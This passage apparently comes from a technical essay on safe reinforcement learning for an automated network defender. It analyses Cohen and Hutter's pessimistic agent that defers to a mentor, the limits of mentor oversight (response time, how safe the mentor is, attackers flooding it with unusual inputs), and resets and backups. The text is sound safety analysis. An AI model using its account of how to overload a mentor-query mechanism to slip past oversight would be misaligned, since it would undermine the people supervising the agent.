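Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow environments that depend on the whole history. Their agent keeps just enough of its most probable world-models to cover a share $\beta$ of its belief, such as 95%, and picks the policy with the best worst case among these models. It defers to a mentor when every policy has a worst-case value of zero, or when the mentor could do noticeably better under a randomly sampled model. In the limit, the agent does at least as well as the mentor and its chance of deferring falls to zero.

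The safety result covers events that nobody has described to the agent. Let $E$ be such an event, and let $\mu_E$ be a world-model that matches the true environment until $E$ happens and then gives no reward forever. As long as $E$ has never happened, no observation can count against $\mu_E$ relative to the truth. If $\mu_E$ is among the models the agent keeps, an action that causes $E$ has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent picks something else or asks the mentor. The probability that the agent ever causes $E$ for the first time is at most

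$$\frac{1-\beta}{w(\mu_E)},$$

where $w(\mu_E)$ is the model's initial probability. This covers the agent's whole life. For a risk of 1% and an initial probability of one in a million, $1-\beta$ must be at most $10^{-8}$.

Cohen and Hutter describe the agent as an ideal that is practical only for very simple sets of models. It also suits a defender poorly, because the theorem limits only the agent's actions, not an attacker's. If an intruder copies the customer records, the leak is part of the history of every later action, so all worst-case values are zero and the agent calls the mentor too late. The protection also ends for any kind of event after it happens once.

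### Whether a network defender can rely on a mentor

All three approaches assume that the mentor answers immediately. A defender that makes a decision every five seconds would ask the mentor for help every four minutes on average in the one-dimensional case, and every ten seconds in the ten-dimensional one. If an analyst takes ten minutes to answer, the defender faces 120 decisions in the meantime. It therefore needs a safe holding action, which the theorems do not provide. A program could answer faster, and Cohen and Hutter allow the mentor to be a policy already known to be safe. But the owner could then build a shield around that policy, and the learner would not need to ask at all.

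The mentor must also be safe, since the agent's performance is measured against the mentor's. If an analyst would let through one serious intrusion every ten years, an agent with no regret is no safer. Over an infinite horizon, a mentor with a constant risk of failure is certain to fail, so regret goes to zero simply because the agent can't do worse. Plaut and colleagues advise against using AI in high-stakes applications where no nearly safe mentor exists. An analyst who sees the same ambiguous alerts as the defender may well fall short of this standard.

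Finally, an attacker can deliberately choose unfamiliar inputs. In both models of Plaut and colleagues, the bound on the number of questions contains the diameter of the observed inputs raised to the power $n$. With ten dimensions, doubling the diameter multiplies this term by 1,024. For a fixed diameter, the share of inputs that prompt a question still goes to zero, but an attacker who sends increasingly unfamiliar traffic can keep triggering questions. The mentor may then be busy with harmless but unusual inputs when the real attack arrives. If the operator limits the number of questions, the agent has to guess once it reaches the limit, as in the negative theorem.

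The owner can restrict this attack by limiting each input to a fixed range, but some different situations will then produce the same inputs.

### Resets and backups

A mistake that the owner can undo is no longer a trap, so ordinary learning by trial and error becomes possible again. With a tested backup, the destruction of a database becomes an outage. The designer can then remove the destroyed-database state from the forbidden set $U$ and count the lost time against the availability clause. One such loss every 100 days, with a four-hour recovery, causes 0.17% downtime. This is within the earlier 0.5% limit on average downtime, but each recovery breaks the ten-minute limit on a single outage.

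Backups can't make stolen records secret again, so a data leak stays in $U$. The backup also becomes a target. The five-machine network has a rule against losing the database and backup servers together because that loss would be permanent. An offline copy is safer, but only if the owner made it before the intrusion. If the intruder has been in the network for 60 days and the owner keeps copies for 30 days, every copy may contain the intruder's software.

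Regular resets can also stop an attack that has not yet succeeded. If the intruder needs at least 12 moves to reach the records and the defender returns the whole network to a clean state after every 11, the intruder never reaches them, however often its moves succeed. At five seconds a move, this would mean a reset every 55 seconds, which is impractical for a company network but might be possible for one part of it, such as passwords that expire quickly. The reset must also remove everything the intruder has gained, because a stolen password that still works afterwards lets the intruder start closer to the records next time.
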